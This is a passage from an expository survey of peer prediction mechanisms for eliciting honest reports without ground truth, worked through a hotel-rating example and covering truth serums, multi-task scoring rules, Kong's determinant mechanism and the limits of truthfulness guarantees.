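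Suppose Ana's stay was bad and Ben's was good. Ben forecasts an 85% chance that Carla votes "good". Ana's vote changes this to 70% if she votes "bad" or 100% if she votes "good". If she knew about both stays, she would put the chance at 70%, so voting "bad" is best. If Ben's stay was also bad, he forecasts 60%, and Ana's vote changes this to 20% or 100%. Knowing about both stays, she would put the chance at 45%, which is closer to 20%, so "bad" is again the better vote. Under the quadratic rule, the closer forecast always earns more on average, which isn't true of the logarithmic rule. Ben's forecast uses only his own stay. Adding Ana's would move it in the direction of her experience, so an honest vote always moves it the right way.

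The repair has a weakness that the original serum doesn't. If all the guests vote "good" and forecast 100% "good", each earns the maximum of two points, which is more than honest guests get.

Radanovic and Faltings (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*, extend the idea to any number of answers with a simpler payment. If Ana's vote matches Ben's, she earns 1 divided by the share that Ben forecast for that answer. Otherwise she earns nothing for her vote. In the hotel example, a match on "good" pays 1/0.85, or about 1.18, and a match on "bad" pays 1/0.40 = 2.50. After a bad stay, Ana expects to earn 1.00 by voting "bad" and 0.71 by voting "good". After a good stay, she expects 1.00 for "good" and 0.38 for "bad". A match on "bad" pays 2.1 times as much as a match on "good", which is within the range of 1.5 to 5.7 that makes honesty an equilibrium. The previous section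 worked out that range from the prior, but here the payments are set by the guests' own forecasts. Those payments can be too high, since a match pays 100 if a peer forecasts 1% "bad" and then votes "bad".

For three or more answers, this payment works if signals are *self-predicting*:

Pr(peer sees s | I saw s) > Pr(peer sees s | I saw s′) for every other signal s′.

So a guest who saw s must think s more likely for others than a guest who saw anything else would, though she may still think something else is more likely than s. This is weaker than the self-dominating condition that output agreement needs, and Ana's bad stay meets it because 40% is more than 15%. It can fail if guests are describing different things, for example if each reports how crowded her own restaurant was.

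Some later designs drop the condition. *Beyond the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Zhang, 2013) works with at least three agents and more than two possible answers. It does this by having participants do the updating themselves, which Miller and colleagues' site had to do from a known prior. *Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2014) allows small groups and answers on a continuous scale, provided the prior is smooth enough.

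### Forecasts before and after the stay

These mechanisms can still fail when guests start from different beliefs. After a good stay, the Ana who read about the change of ownership would vote "bad" under the robust serum, as under the original. The 2013 payment of Radanovic and Faltings happens to keep her honest, but a guest who initially saw only a 30% chance of high quality would vote "bad" after a good stay under that one too. A single forecast cannot fix this, because the same forecast can follow a good or a bad stay. A guest who forecasts 60% "good" may have started from the common prior and had a bad stay, or she may have started with only a 23% chance of high quality and had a good one.

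Two forecasts do separate these guests. In *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, Witkowski and Parkes have the site ask each guest for a forecast at booking and another after the stay. Ana forecasts 60% before her trip and 70% after it. The site infers from the rise that her stay was good, since under any reasonable prior a good stay makes a guest think others are more likely to have one too. It scores both of Ana's forecasts with a proper scoring rule against the vote it infers from Ben's forecasts. The vote it infers from Ana's forecasts affects only what someone else earns, so she has no reason to distort it. Neither guest needs to know anything about the other's prior.

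A second version replaces the later forecast with an ordinary vote, which is easier for guests. The site then adjusts the first forecast by an amount it has fixed in advance, and that amount must not be too large for anyone. In one form it uses

(1 − 2δ) × forecast + 2δ × vote,

counting "good" as 1 and "bad" as 0. Here δ can be at most the gap between what a guest would forecast after a good stay and after a bad one. For Ana the gap is 25 points, so δ = 0.2 is safe. But a guest who was 95% sure of the hotel from the start would move only between 78% and 89%. With δ = 0.2 she would earn more by announcing 79% at booking and voting "good" whatever happened. The site therefore still needs to know something about its guests, namely how little a stay might teach the most stubborn of them.

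Both versions handle only two possible answers, and both require the site to reach people before they have the experience they will report on. A booking site can do that, but a pollster asking about opinions people already hold can't.

### Whether the extra question is worth asking

Witkowski and Parkes suggest asking guests how likely another customer is to recommend the hotel to a friend, perhaps on a scale from 0 to 10. This is little extra work when the vote is yes or no, but for a five-star rating, guests would have to divide 100% among five answers, and many would either guess or leave the page.

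In return, the site no longer needs an assumption that it usually cannot meet. Radanovic and Faltings prove in their 2013 paper that no payment based on votes alone makes honesty an equilibrium for every set of beliefs, even if signals are self-predicting. Their proof swaps two of the answers in one set of beliefs to get another. The site can't tell from votes alone which set its voters hold, so it would need one payment rule that works for both, and that rule would have to satisfy contradictory inequalities.

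| Mechanism | What each agent reports | Fewest agents | Answers | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | Vote | 2 | Any number | Shared, and known to the site |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | Vote and forecast | Large, depends on the prior | Any number | Shared |
| Robust serum | Vote and forecast | 3 | Two | Shared |
| Radanovic and Faltings, 2013 | Vote and forecast | 2 | Any number, if self-predicting | Shared |
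| Forecast before, report after | Forecast, then forecast or vote | 2 | Two | Each agent may have her own |

For a new hotel with few guests and no trustworthy history, asking voters to predict the vote is probably worth the few seconds it takes. A site with thousands of similar hotels needs these predictions less, because it can learn how votes correlate from the votes themselves.

### The surprisingly popular answer

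Forecasts are also useful for combining votes. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose choosing the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. The rule includes no payments and assumes that votes and forecasts are honest.

One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it is a large, historic city. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60% of people vote "yes" in the actual world, where Philadelphia is not the capital, and 90% would vote "yes" in a world where it was. People know these percentages but don't know which world they live in, so their forecasts of the "yes" vote fall between 60% and 90%. The average forecast is therefore higher than the actual 60%. Since "yes" gets fewer votes than predicted, "no" gets more, which makes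 "no" the "surprisingly popular" answer, and it is correct.

An obvious alternative is to give confident voters more weight, since people who know about Harrisburg should be surer of themselves. Prelec and colleagues prove that this cannot work in general, by constructing two questions on which ideal voters would behave identically until someone asks them for forecasts. (The second is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.)

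| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average forecast of "yes" votes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

They tested the rule on 490 items covering state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than majority vote. On the 290 items where they had also asked voters for their confidence, it made 36% fewer errors than majority vote and 24% fewer than votes weighted by confidence. It also made 22% fewer errors than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident, but that difference was not statistically significant.

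In the art-price task, the gain came from correcting for knowledge that the judges shared. They all knew that expensive works are rare, so each leaned towards a low price, and counting votes counted that knowledge once per judge. An average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from half to about a quarter.

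The rule cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge, where most forecasts were close to an even split and so gave the rule little information. These averages are weak evidence of how much the rule would help with an ordinary list of questions. Every capital question named the state's most populous city, which is what misleads voters in the Philadelphia example, and the experimenters picked general-knowledge questions so that the majority would be wrong about half the time. The panels were also small, with between 20 and 51 people in most studies.

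The rule finds the answer that best fits the evidence people have, so misleading evidence produces a misleading answer. With three or more answers, several may get more votes than forecast. Prelec and colleagues have a corrected formula for that case, but it assumes that an answer's voters believe in it more strongly than anyone else does. Voters who find forecasting too hard and guess 50% do less damage, since they only push the result back towards the majority.

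A misinformed minority is harder to deal with. Suppose 15% of people have heard a false rumour that a city is no longer a capital, and everyone else has never heard it and forecasts near-unanimous agreement. The rumour will be surprisingly popular. The proof excludes this case by assuming that voters know how often such beliefs arise in each possible world, but real voters may not know this. Voters can also cheat by submitting a low forecast for the answer they want to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying voters with the Bayesian Truth Serum to discourage this.

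### Letting later forecasts settle earlier ones

In a prediction market, people take turns revising a published probability, and each earns money for moving it closer to the eventual outcome. Like the surprisingly popular rule, a prediction market lets a few informed people overrule the majority, but it normally needs an outcome to score forecasts against. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) replaces the outcome with the market's last forecast.

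For the hotel, the market might open with an 80% probability of high quality. Guests arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each one the market closes with a small fixed probability. Every guest except the last few then earns

Σ r(i) log [new(i)/old(i)],

where r is the final forecast, "new" is her forecast, "old" is the one before it, and i runs over high and low quality. If Ana has a bad stay and lowers the probability from 80% to 40%, and the market closes at 5%, she earns 1.01. Had she pretended that her stay was good and raised it to 90%, she would have lost 0.65 at the same closing forecast.

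Paying Ana according to the *next* guest's forecast would not work as well. The next guest sees Ana's forecast and takes it into account. Ana could gain by exaggerating, because two forecasts that agree on something near certainty earn more than two that agree on 60%. If the next guest couldn't see her forecast, she would do better to move it towards the prior. Both incentives to misreport weaken as more guests with independent experiences report after her, because their evidence outweighs hers. A formula from Srinivasan and colleagues guarantees that honesty is the first guest's best choice in the hotel example once 29 later guests have reported.

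The last 29 guests would therefore get a flat fee, which gives them no reason to lie or to make an effort, but no guest knows in advance whether she will be one of them. If the market has a 1% chance of closing after each forecast, it attracts 100 guests on average, and each has about a 75% chance that her payment will depend on her forecast. Guests who just repeat the previous forecast, as in the lazy equilibrium, earn nothing if they are scored.

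In a self-resolving market, each guest gives a single forecast about the hotel itself instead of a separate vote, and the closing forecast already combines their judgments. But this method again assumes a common prior, and guests must be able to infer from earlier forecasts what kind of stay each forecaster had. Their experiences must also be independent given the hotel's quality. If 30 guests all had a bad night because the same boiler broke, the market would count that one breakdown as 30 pieces of evidence about the hotel and pay everyone accordingly.

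## Correcting for chance agreement across many tasks

Two guests of the same hotel often cast the same vote, partly because they saw the same place and partly because most votes are "good". Votes on two different hotels can match only for the second reason. A site with thousands of similar hotels can therefore estimate how much agreement to expect by chance, and pay guests only for agreement beyond that. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposed the first mechanism of this kind. The mechanism is minimal, because guests submit only their votes, and multi-task, because the site scores each guest using votes on several similar hotels.

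### Subtracting the agreement between different hotels

Suppose Ana and Ben have both stayed at the Harbour Hotel. Ana has also stayed at the Mill, and Ben at the Station. Ana gains a point if she and Ben cast the same vote on the Harbour. She loses a point if her vote on the Mill matches his vote on the Station.

All the hotels are like the well-regarded one in the earlier example, and each has an 80% chance of high quality, independently of the others. Two honest guests of the same hotel both vote "good" with probability 0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.68 and both vote "bad" with probability 0.08, so they agree 76% of the time. An honest guest votes "good" 80% of the time overall, so honest votes on different hotels agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. (The two 0.68s match by coincidence.) Honest guests therefore earn 0.76 − 0.68 = 0.08 points on average. If everyone always votes "good",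 Ana gains and loses a point every time, for a score of 0. Guests who vote at random also earn 0 on average, even if they say "good" 80% of the time to look realistic.

In one version of the mechanism, the site uses each vote once for the gain and once for the deduction. After a bad stay, Ana's "bad" matches Ben's vote on the same hotel 40% of the time and a vote on another hotel 20% of the time, so it earns 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2 on average. Voting "good" would earn 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. After a good stay, "good" earns +0.05 and "bad" −0.05. For "bad" to be Ana's better vote, it only has to match Ben's vote on the same hotel more often than it matches a vote on another hotel, whereas under output agreement it had to be the most likely match.

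An honest guest's average can also be written as

2 × P(high) × P(low) × (0.9 − 0.4)² = 0.08,

where the bracket is the difference that quality makes to the chance of a good stay. The payment shrinks if guests are bad at telling good hotels from poor ones, or if nearly all hotels are the same. Dasgupta and Ghosh were mostly interested in paid work such as spotting adult images, where a worker can declare every image clean without looking. If judging a stay properly costs Ana 50 cents' worth of effort, the site has to pay at least 0.50/0.08 = €6.25 per point. If 98% of the hotels were high quality, it would have to pay about €51.

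Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working at full effort and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives workers a higher payoff, even if workers differ in ability or choose their answers at random. If each task also has some chance, however small, of an honest report from a trusted agent, full effort and honesty is essentially the only equilibrium.

The payments are noisy, though. On a single comparison, an honest guest facing honest peers gains a point 24% of the time, loses one 16% of the time and otherwise gets nothing. Averaging the deduction over many pairs of hotels reduces this noise.

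### When there are more than two answers

With three or more possible answers, guests can score higher by using one answer for two different opinions than by reporting honestly. Suppose the site now offers "poor", "fair" and "good", which honest guests choose 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. Each cell below shows how often Ana and Ben would give that pair of answers for the same hotel, minus how often they would give it for two different hotels.

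| | Ben: "poor" | Ben: "fair" | Ben: "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: "poor" | 0.08 − 0.04 = +0.04 | 0.08 − 0.06 = +0.02 | 0.04 − 0.10 = −0.06 |
| Ana: "fair" | 0.08 − 0.06 = +0.02 | 0.12 − 0.09 = +0.03 | 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05 |
| Ana: "good" | 0.04 − 0.10 = −0.06 | 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05 | 0.36 − 0.25 = +0.11 |

If the site rewards only identical answers, honest guests earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.11 = 0.18. But one guest's poor stay makes it more likely that another guest's stay was fair. If Ana and Ben both report every poor stay as "fair", they also collect the two cells of +0.02 and earn 0.22, and the site can no longer tell poor hotels from fair ones.

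Shnayder and colleagues fix this with a mechanism called Correlated Agreement. The site treats two answers as matching whenever their cell in the table is positive. Ana's "poor" now matches Ben's "fair", so honest guests earn an average of 0.22, the sum of the positive cells, and no other way of reporting earns more. Every row and column of the table sums to zero, so a guest who ignores her stays when reporting still earns nothing on average.

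In this version, the rows for "poor" and "fair" have the same pattern of signs, so Ana is paid the same whichever of the two she reports. She has a reason to notice that her stay wasn't good, but no financial reason to say how bad it was. Longer scales can avoid this. If each grade on a five-point scale is positively related only to itself and its neighbours, every row has a different pattern, and confusing two grades costs her money.

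Shnayder and colleagues checked how often these problems arise in 325,523 student peer assessments, covering 104 questions, from a large online-course platform. Rewarding identical grades would have been safe for about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of those with four or five. Correlated Agreement could distinguish all the grades for roughly half of the questions.

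The site needs only the signs in the table, so guests may differ in how perceptive they are as long as the signs stay the same. If the site doesn't know the signs, it can estimate them from the votes. It splits the hotels at random into two halves and uses the signs estimated from each half to score the other, so that no vote affects the rule that scores it. Guests could still try to distort the rule for the other half, but they have little to gain, because the best they can do under any such rule is the sum of the positive cells, which they already get by voting honestly if the estimates are right. The number of hotels that guarantees good enough estimates grows with the cube of the number of possible answers, so a question with five possible answers may need about 16 times as many hotels as one with two.

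### Dividing by how common an answer is

The site can also correct for chance agreement by dividing the reward for a match by the answer's published share of votes. Under the rule in *Peer Truth Serum*, Ana earns 1/R if her vote matches Ben's and nothing if it differs, where R is that share. If 80% of votes on comparable hotels are "good", a match on "good" pays 1/0.8 = €1.25 and a match on "bad" pays 1/0.2 = €5. After a bad stay, Ana expects 0.4/0.2 = €2 from voting "bad" and 0.6/0.8 = €0.75 from voting "good". After a good stay, she expects €1.06 from "good" and €0.75 from "bad". A guest who knows only the published shares expects €1 from either vote. If the site deducts €1 per vote, that guest earns nothing on average, while an honest guest earns an average of €0.25.

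Guests must share a prior, but they may draw different conclusions from the same stay, as long as the self-predicting condition from the previous section holds.

The published share doesn't have to be exactly right. With the beliefs in the hotel example, honesty is best as long as R for "good" is between 60% and 85%. Suppose a new site has no history and starts at 50%. After a bad stay, Ana expects €0.80 from "bad" and €1.20 from "good", so she votes "good". Her false vote moves the published share towards the true one, and once the share passes 60%, she expects more from an honest vote. *Peer Truth Serum* calls such reports helpful, and proves that the published shares converge on the true ones if guests start out better informed than the site.

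Collusion is a bigger problem. If R stays fixed and all guests vote "bad", each of them earns €5, four times the honest average of €1.25, and anyone who votes differently gets nothing. Guests can do this with any rare answer, and they earn more the rarer it is. Updating R reduces the gain, because once every counted vote is "bad", a match pays only €1. But a long history slows the correction. If the site already has 10,000 votes and the next 1,000 are all "bad", the share of "bad" rises only from 20% to 27%, and a match still pays €3.67. Dasgupta and Ghosh's subtraction avoids this problem because it calculates the expected agreement from the same guests' current votes.

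### Payment as shared information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, found a common principle behind these rules. The site should pay Ana for the information that her reports and Ben's have in common. The standard measure of this is Shannon's mutual information,

Σ P(a, b) log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

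where a is Ana's report, b is Ben's, and the sum covers all pairs of reports. It is zero if the reports are independent. For honest guests in the two-answer hotel example, it is 0.028 in natural logarithms.

However Ana alters her signal before reporting it, even by relabelling the answers, her report can't carry more information about Ben's report than the signal did. This is the data processing inequality, and altering the signal is called "garbling". For example, if Ana reports half of her bad stays as "good", the mutual information drops from 0.028 to 0.012. If the site's average payments equal a measure that obeys this inequality, Ana can't gain by garbling. This holds whatever strategy Ben uses, provided they don't coordinate, whereas the earlier mechanisms needed Ben to be honest.

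Several earlier mechanisms fit this description. Under the mechanism of Miller and colleagues with the logarithmic rule, an honest guest averages −0.473, and a forecast based only on the prior would average −0.500. The difference, computed before rounding, is the mutual information of 0.028. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment corresponds to another measure, half the sum of the absolute differences between the joint and product probabilities. In the hotel example, the four differences are 0.04 each, so the measure is 0.08. Kong and Schoenebeck also fit the Bayesian Truth Serum into the framework.

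To pay by mutual information directly, the site would need to know the probability of each pair of reports. It can estimate these probabilities from votes, but the logarithm of an estimate does not, on average, equal the logarithm of the true value. The payments are therefore correct on average only in the limit of infinitely many hotels.

### Kong's determinant

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, replaced the logarithm with a measure that a site can estimate from a few votes. It uses the table of joint probabilities:

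| | Ben votes "good" | Ben votes "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Ana votes "good" | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Ana votes "bad" | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The determinant of this table is 0.68 × 0.08 − 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.04. If Ana always votes "good", the rows become (0.80, 0.20) and (0, 0), and the determinant is 0. The same happens whenever her votes don't depend on how her stays went, because one row is then a multiple of the other. If she reports half of her bad stays as "good", the determinant falls to 0.02. In general, her strategy multiplies the determinant by a number between −1 and 1, and only voting honestly or always swapping the two labels preserves its absolute value.

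A site can't pay the determinant itself without knowing which sign to expect. If Ana and Ben have opposite tastes, honest reports give a negative determinant, and Ana could turn her loss into a gain by swapping "good" and "bad". Squaring the determinant removes that incentive. But if the site squares a single estimate, it would also pay for random votes, because they can produce a nonzero determinant by luck, and its square is always positive.

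Kong therefore splits the hotels into two sets with none in common. For each set, the site counts how often each pair of votes occurred and takes the determinant of the counts. The payment is the product of the two determinants. Random variation in one set is independent of random variation in the other, so the average of the product is the product of the averages. This makes the average payment proportional to the squared determinant. In Kong's illustration, two people with opposite tastes answer 11 questions. The two determinants are −6 and −4, so each person earns 24.

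With two possible answers, the guarantee holds for as few as four hotels, two in each set, but the payments are then too uneven for practical use. The determinant for a set of two hotels is 1 if Ana and Ben agree on "good" for one hotel and on "bad" for the other. It is −1 if they disagree about both hotels in opposite directions, and 0 otherwise. Honest guests average 0.08 for each set, so the product averages 0.0064, and they receive nothing more than 98% of the time. If Ana values the effort of judging each stay at €0.50, the site would have to pay at least €312.50 per point to make judging all four worthwhile, and she would sometimes owe that much.

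Kong's proof assumes that guests treat every hotel the same way. Ana might instead look over all her stays and adjust her votes, for example to avoid rating every hotel "bad". Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, shows that this gains her nothing if the other guests treat every hotel the same way. But if Ana and Ben agree in advance to vote "good, bad, good, bad" in the order the site counts the hotels, each earns a full point every time, while honest voting earns an average of 0.0064. Kong has each guest receive the tasks in a separate random order and without communication, which makes such a pattern hard to arrange.

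The site can also use the determinant to grade its guests. Kong proves that if at least three guests give informative votes, and their errors are independent given a hotel's true quality, then the difference between two guests' average payments is proportional to the difference in how well their votes match the hotels' true quality, as measured by the squared determinant. With enough hotels, the site can therefore rank guests by accuracy without learning the true quality of any hotel.

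### How many tasks are enough

Four tasks are the minimum for this kind of guarantee. In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (August 2026), Aznag, Bowers and colleagues looked for payments that average zero when votes are independent and that nobody can raise by garbling their votes, however the votes are related. With three or fewer tasks, every such payment averages zero even for honest agents. With two possible answers and four or five tasks, the squared determinant is the only measure that works, apart from rescaled versions of it. With six tasks, other measures also work.

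In the proof for two answers, the chance of seeing a particular list of votes on k hotels is a product of k probabilities from the table, so the average payment is a polynomial of degree at most k in those probabilities. This average can never be negative, and it must be zero when votes are independent, which is when the determinant is zero. Because the determinant changes sign there, its square must be a factor of the polynomial. The determinant has degree two, so its square has degree four, and the site needs at least four hotels.

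Dasgupta and Ghosh's use of three hotels is consistent with this. Their average payment is twice the determinant itself, which works only because they assume that guests' votes are positively related.

Aznag and colleagues also found a less noisy scoring rule for four tasks. It awards 8/3 of a point if the two agents agree on "good" twice and on "bad" twice, or if they disagree twice in each direction. It deducts 4/3 of a point if each of the four possible pairs of votes occurs once, and gives zero otherwise. For honest guests in the hotel example, the score's variance is 44% lower than under a version of Kong's rule scaled to give the same expected score.

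*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, June 2026) extends the count to longer scales. If both agents choose among n answers, 2n tasks are necessary and sufficient. For five-star ratings, the site would need ten hotels that Ana and Ben have both visited. That is reasonable for two annotators labelling the same batch of images, but very few pairs of travellers would qualify. Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism needs only one hotel in common.

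Kong also proves that any such payment misses some relationships between agents' answers. With three answers, for instance, a guest's reaction to one answer may be halfway between her reactions to the other two. The determinant is then zero even if the votes are clearly related, so honest agents earn nothing. If Ana rates hotels from one to five stars and Ben votes only "good" or "bad", Ana's average payment must be zero under every rule that meets the conditions.

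One way to avoid these limits is to let the number of tasks vary. In a scheme from Aznag and colleagues, the site goes through hotels that both guests have rated until Ana repeats her first answer. She gains a point if Ben's answers for the first and last of these hotels match each other, and loses a point if his answers for the first two match each other. With two possible answers, this takes three hotels on average. The scheme works for scales of different lengths and rewards any relationship between the votes. Their faster version averages three hotels for any number of possible answers, but it gives higher scores the longer the sequence lasts, so Ana could raise her score by avoiding her first answer.

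When more tasks are available, the site can choose among measures. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2021) constructs a family of them and shows that the determinant may not get the most effort for the money.

### Recovering the score that the truth would give

Surrogate scoring rules, which Yang Liu and Yiling Chen developed with Juntao Wang, use many tasks to stand in for the inspector from the first section. Ana reports the probability that the hotel is high quality. The site would like to score her forecast against the hotel's true quality with a proper scoring rule, but it has only Ben's vote. If the site knows how often Ben is wrong, it can correct for his errors.

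At a high-quality hotel, Ben votes "bad" 10% of the time. At a low-quality hotel, he votes "good" 40% of the time. Let H be the score that Ana's forecast would earn if the hotel were high quality, and L the score if it were low quality. The site pays her

- 1.2H − 0.2L if Ben votes "good",
- 1.8L − 0.8H if Ben votes "bad".

If the hotel is high quality, Ana's average payment is 0.9 × (1.2H − 0.2L) + 0.1 × (1.8L − 0.8H) = H. If it is low quality, the average is 0.4 × (1.2H − 0.2L) + 0.6 × (1.8L − 0.8H) = L. Her average payment is therefore the same as if she were scored against an inspector's verdict, so she does best by stating her true belief.

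The site can estimate Ben's error rates from groups of three guests who rated the same hotels. It counts how often one guest votes "good" (80%), how often two guests both do (68%) and how often all three do (59.6%). These three numbers determine the share of high-quality hotels and the two error rates, except that the site can't distinguish mostly good hotels with honest guests from mostly bad hotels with guests who report the opposite of what they saw. To do that, it needs one more fact, such as that most hotels are high quality.

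The correction adds noise, and it adds more the worse Ben is at judging hotels. If he voted the same way at good and bad hotels, the formula would divide by zero. Liu, Wang and Chen tested the method on 14 datasets of human forecasts about events with known outcomes and found that the surrogate scores tracked the forecasters' true accuracy. This makes the method attractive for grading as well as payment, although its guarantee, like that of Correlated Agreement with estimated signs, depends on having many tasks.

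### What makes two hotels comparable

These multi-task methods all assume that the tasks are alike before anyone looks at them. The same probabilities must govern the votes on every hotel, and the votes on one hotel must be independent of the votes on another. Under this assumption, Kong's guests no longer need to agree on what those probabilities are.

The assumption fails when a guest knows something about a particular hotel in advance. Suppose Ana has read that the Harbour changed hands, and gives it a 40% chance of high quality. After a good stay there, she thinks Ben's stay has a 70% chance of being good. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, voting "good" earns her 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1 and voting "bad" earns her +0.1. So she votes "bad", as she did under the mechanism of Miller and colleagues and the Bayesian Truth Serum.

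Differences that everyone can see are worse, because guests can coordinate on them. Suppose half the hotels on the site are luxury hotels and half are hostels, and guests always vote "good" for luxury hotels and "bad" for hostels, regardless of how their stays went. Votes on the same hotel then always match, and votes on two hotels picked at random match half the time, so each guest earns 0.5 points per comparison. That is the most anyone can earn under the rule, and more than six times what honest guests earned in the hotel example.

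A booking site can reduce the problem by comparing luxury hotels only with each other, and by further grouping hotels by whatever else guests can see before they arrive. But each division leaves fewer votes in each group, and the site may not know everything its guests know. Groups of similar tasks are harder to define for pairs of chatbot responses, since one pair may be nearly a tie and the next an obvious choice.

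## What the guarantees cover and where they stop

Every mechanism so far makes honesty an equilibrium under some assumptions. The guarantees differ in what happens when Ben isn't honest, when everyone settles on another way of voting, or when Ana cares about more than her average score.

### Grades of truthfulness

The table shows Ana's average score under three of the earlier mechanisms, for the well-regarded hotels where 80% of stays are good. "Swapping" means voting "bad" after every good stay and "good" after every bad one.

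| | Miller and colleagues | Dasgupta and Ghosh | Kong's determinant, four hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both vote honestly | −0.473 | +0.08 | +0.0064 |
| Only Ana swaps | −0.629 | −0.08 | +0.0064 |
| Only Ben swaps | −1.460 | −0.08 | +0.0064 |
| Both swap | −0.925 | +0.08 | +0.0064 |
| Both always vote "good" | −0.163 | 0 | 0 |

All three mechanisms have a truthful equilibrium, because Ana can't gain by reporting dishonestly while Ben reports honestly. The equilibrium isn't strict for the determinant mechanism, since Ana loses nothing if she alone swaps her answers.

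Shnayder and colleagues call a mechanism *informed truthful* if no combination of strategies scores higher than honesty by everyone, and strategies that ignore the signal score strictly lower. The other two mechanisms pass this test, but the mechanism of Miller and colleagues fails because guests score −0.163 if they all vote "good" and −0.473 if they all vote honestly.

A *strongly truthful* mechanism pays honest reporting strictly more than every other combination of strategies except relabelling, which may tie. A rule can be informed truthful without meeting this standard. Suppose a site could detect without error whether Ana's and Ben's votes were related, and paid each of them one euro if they were. Honest guests would get the euro and guests who ignored their stays wouldn't, so the rule would be informed truthful. But Ana would also get the euro if she reported half of her bad stays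 as "good", so it wouldn't be strongly truthful. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the same misreporting would halve her score.

A mechanism is *dominantly truthful* if honesty is at least as good for Ana as any other strategy, whatever Ben does. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule isn't dominantly truthful, because if Ben swaps, Ana earns +0.08 by swapping too and −0.08 by staying honest. With the determinant, she earns the same either way. Kong's guarantee assumes that guests already know how their stays went. If judging a stay takes effort, the definition has to change, because no comparison with Ben can make Ana's effort worthwhile when he makes none.

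All of these definitions concern averages. *Stochastically dominant* truthfulness concerns the whole range of scores Ana might get. Against honest peers, honesty must give her at least as good a chance as any other strategy of reaching every possible score t:

Pr(honest score ≥ t) ≥ Pr(other score ≥ t) for every t.

Ana then does best by being honest as long as she prefers higher scores to lower ones, even if she is risk-averse or only wants to reach a certain score. But this guarantee doesn't cover collusion. Output agreement, for example, provides it when signals are self-dominating, yet guests who all vote "good" match every time and score higher than they would by voting honestly.

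| Mechanism | Grade | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | Stochastically dominant | Self-dominating signals |
| Miller and colleagues | Truthful equilibrium | Shared prior, known to the site |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | Truthful equilibrium; no other equilibrium pays more in total | Shared prior, very large crowd |
| Robust serum | Truthful equilibrium | Shared prior, two answers |
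| Peer Truth Serum | Truthful equilibrium | Self-predicting signals, roughly correct published shares |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | Strongly truthful | Similar tasks, two answers, positively related votes |
| Correlated Agreement | Informed truthful | Similar tasks, signs of the correlations known |
| Kong's determinant | Dominantly and informed truthful | Similar tasks, at least twice as many as there are possible answers |

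The last three rows also assume that each guest follows the same strategy for every hotel.

### No payment rule fits every set of beliefs

Suppose a site pays Ana based only on the votes on one hotel. Her stay then affects her best vote only through her forecast of Ben's vote. With two possible votes, any payment rule sets a single cut-off for this forecast, such as 50% under output agreement or 74% in the example for Miller and colleagues' mechanism. Honesty is strictly best only if the forecasts of all guests with a good stay fall on one side of the cut-off and those of all guests with a bad stay fall on the other.

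This is impossible if guests may hold any prior, because two guests can make the same forecast after opposite stays, as in the earlier example of a 60% forecast. The site's payments would have to lead them to vote differently, but both guests expect the same payment for any given vote.

*The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (Zheng, Yu and Chen, 2021) describes the general version of this result, which Rafael Frongillo and Jens Witkowski proved in 2017. With more than two answers, the cut-off becomes a "power diagram", which divides the space of possible forecasts into regions with straight edges, one for each answer. A payment rule can make honesty strictly best exactly when every forecast that can accompany an answer lies inside that answer's region.

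Votes on other hotels help because they let the cut-off vary. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the cut-off is the overall share of "good" votes, which the site doesn't need to know.

Zheng and colleagues work out exactly when this can succeed for mechanisms that score each task separately. They group the sets of beliefs the site considers possible by the overall distribution of the peers' votes. Within each group, a power diagram must separate the forecasts that go with different answers. The numbers that define the diagram must also be linear functions, up to a constant, of the probabilities of the peers' votes on the other tasks. This is because the site sees only a sample of those votes, and its average payment is an average over the possible samples.

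The condition fails if the site can't tell whether Ana and Ben have similar or opposite tastes. Suppose 80% of Ben's votes are "good". If their tastes are similar, Ana might put the chance that Ben votes "good" at 85% after a good stay. If their tastes are opposite, she might give the same forecast after a bad stay. The overall share and the forecast are the same in both cases, so no rule that scores each hotel separately can make both honest votes strictly best. The determinant avoids this problem by scoring all the hotels together and allowing a tie between honesty and swapping.

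### Why relabelling is hard to rule out

Suppose 80% of stays in one city are good. A second city is identical except that "good" and "bad" are switched throughout, so 20% of its stays are good. If every guest in one city votes the opposite of what they think, their reports look exactly like honest reports from the other.

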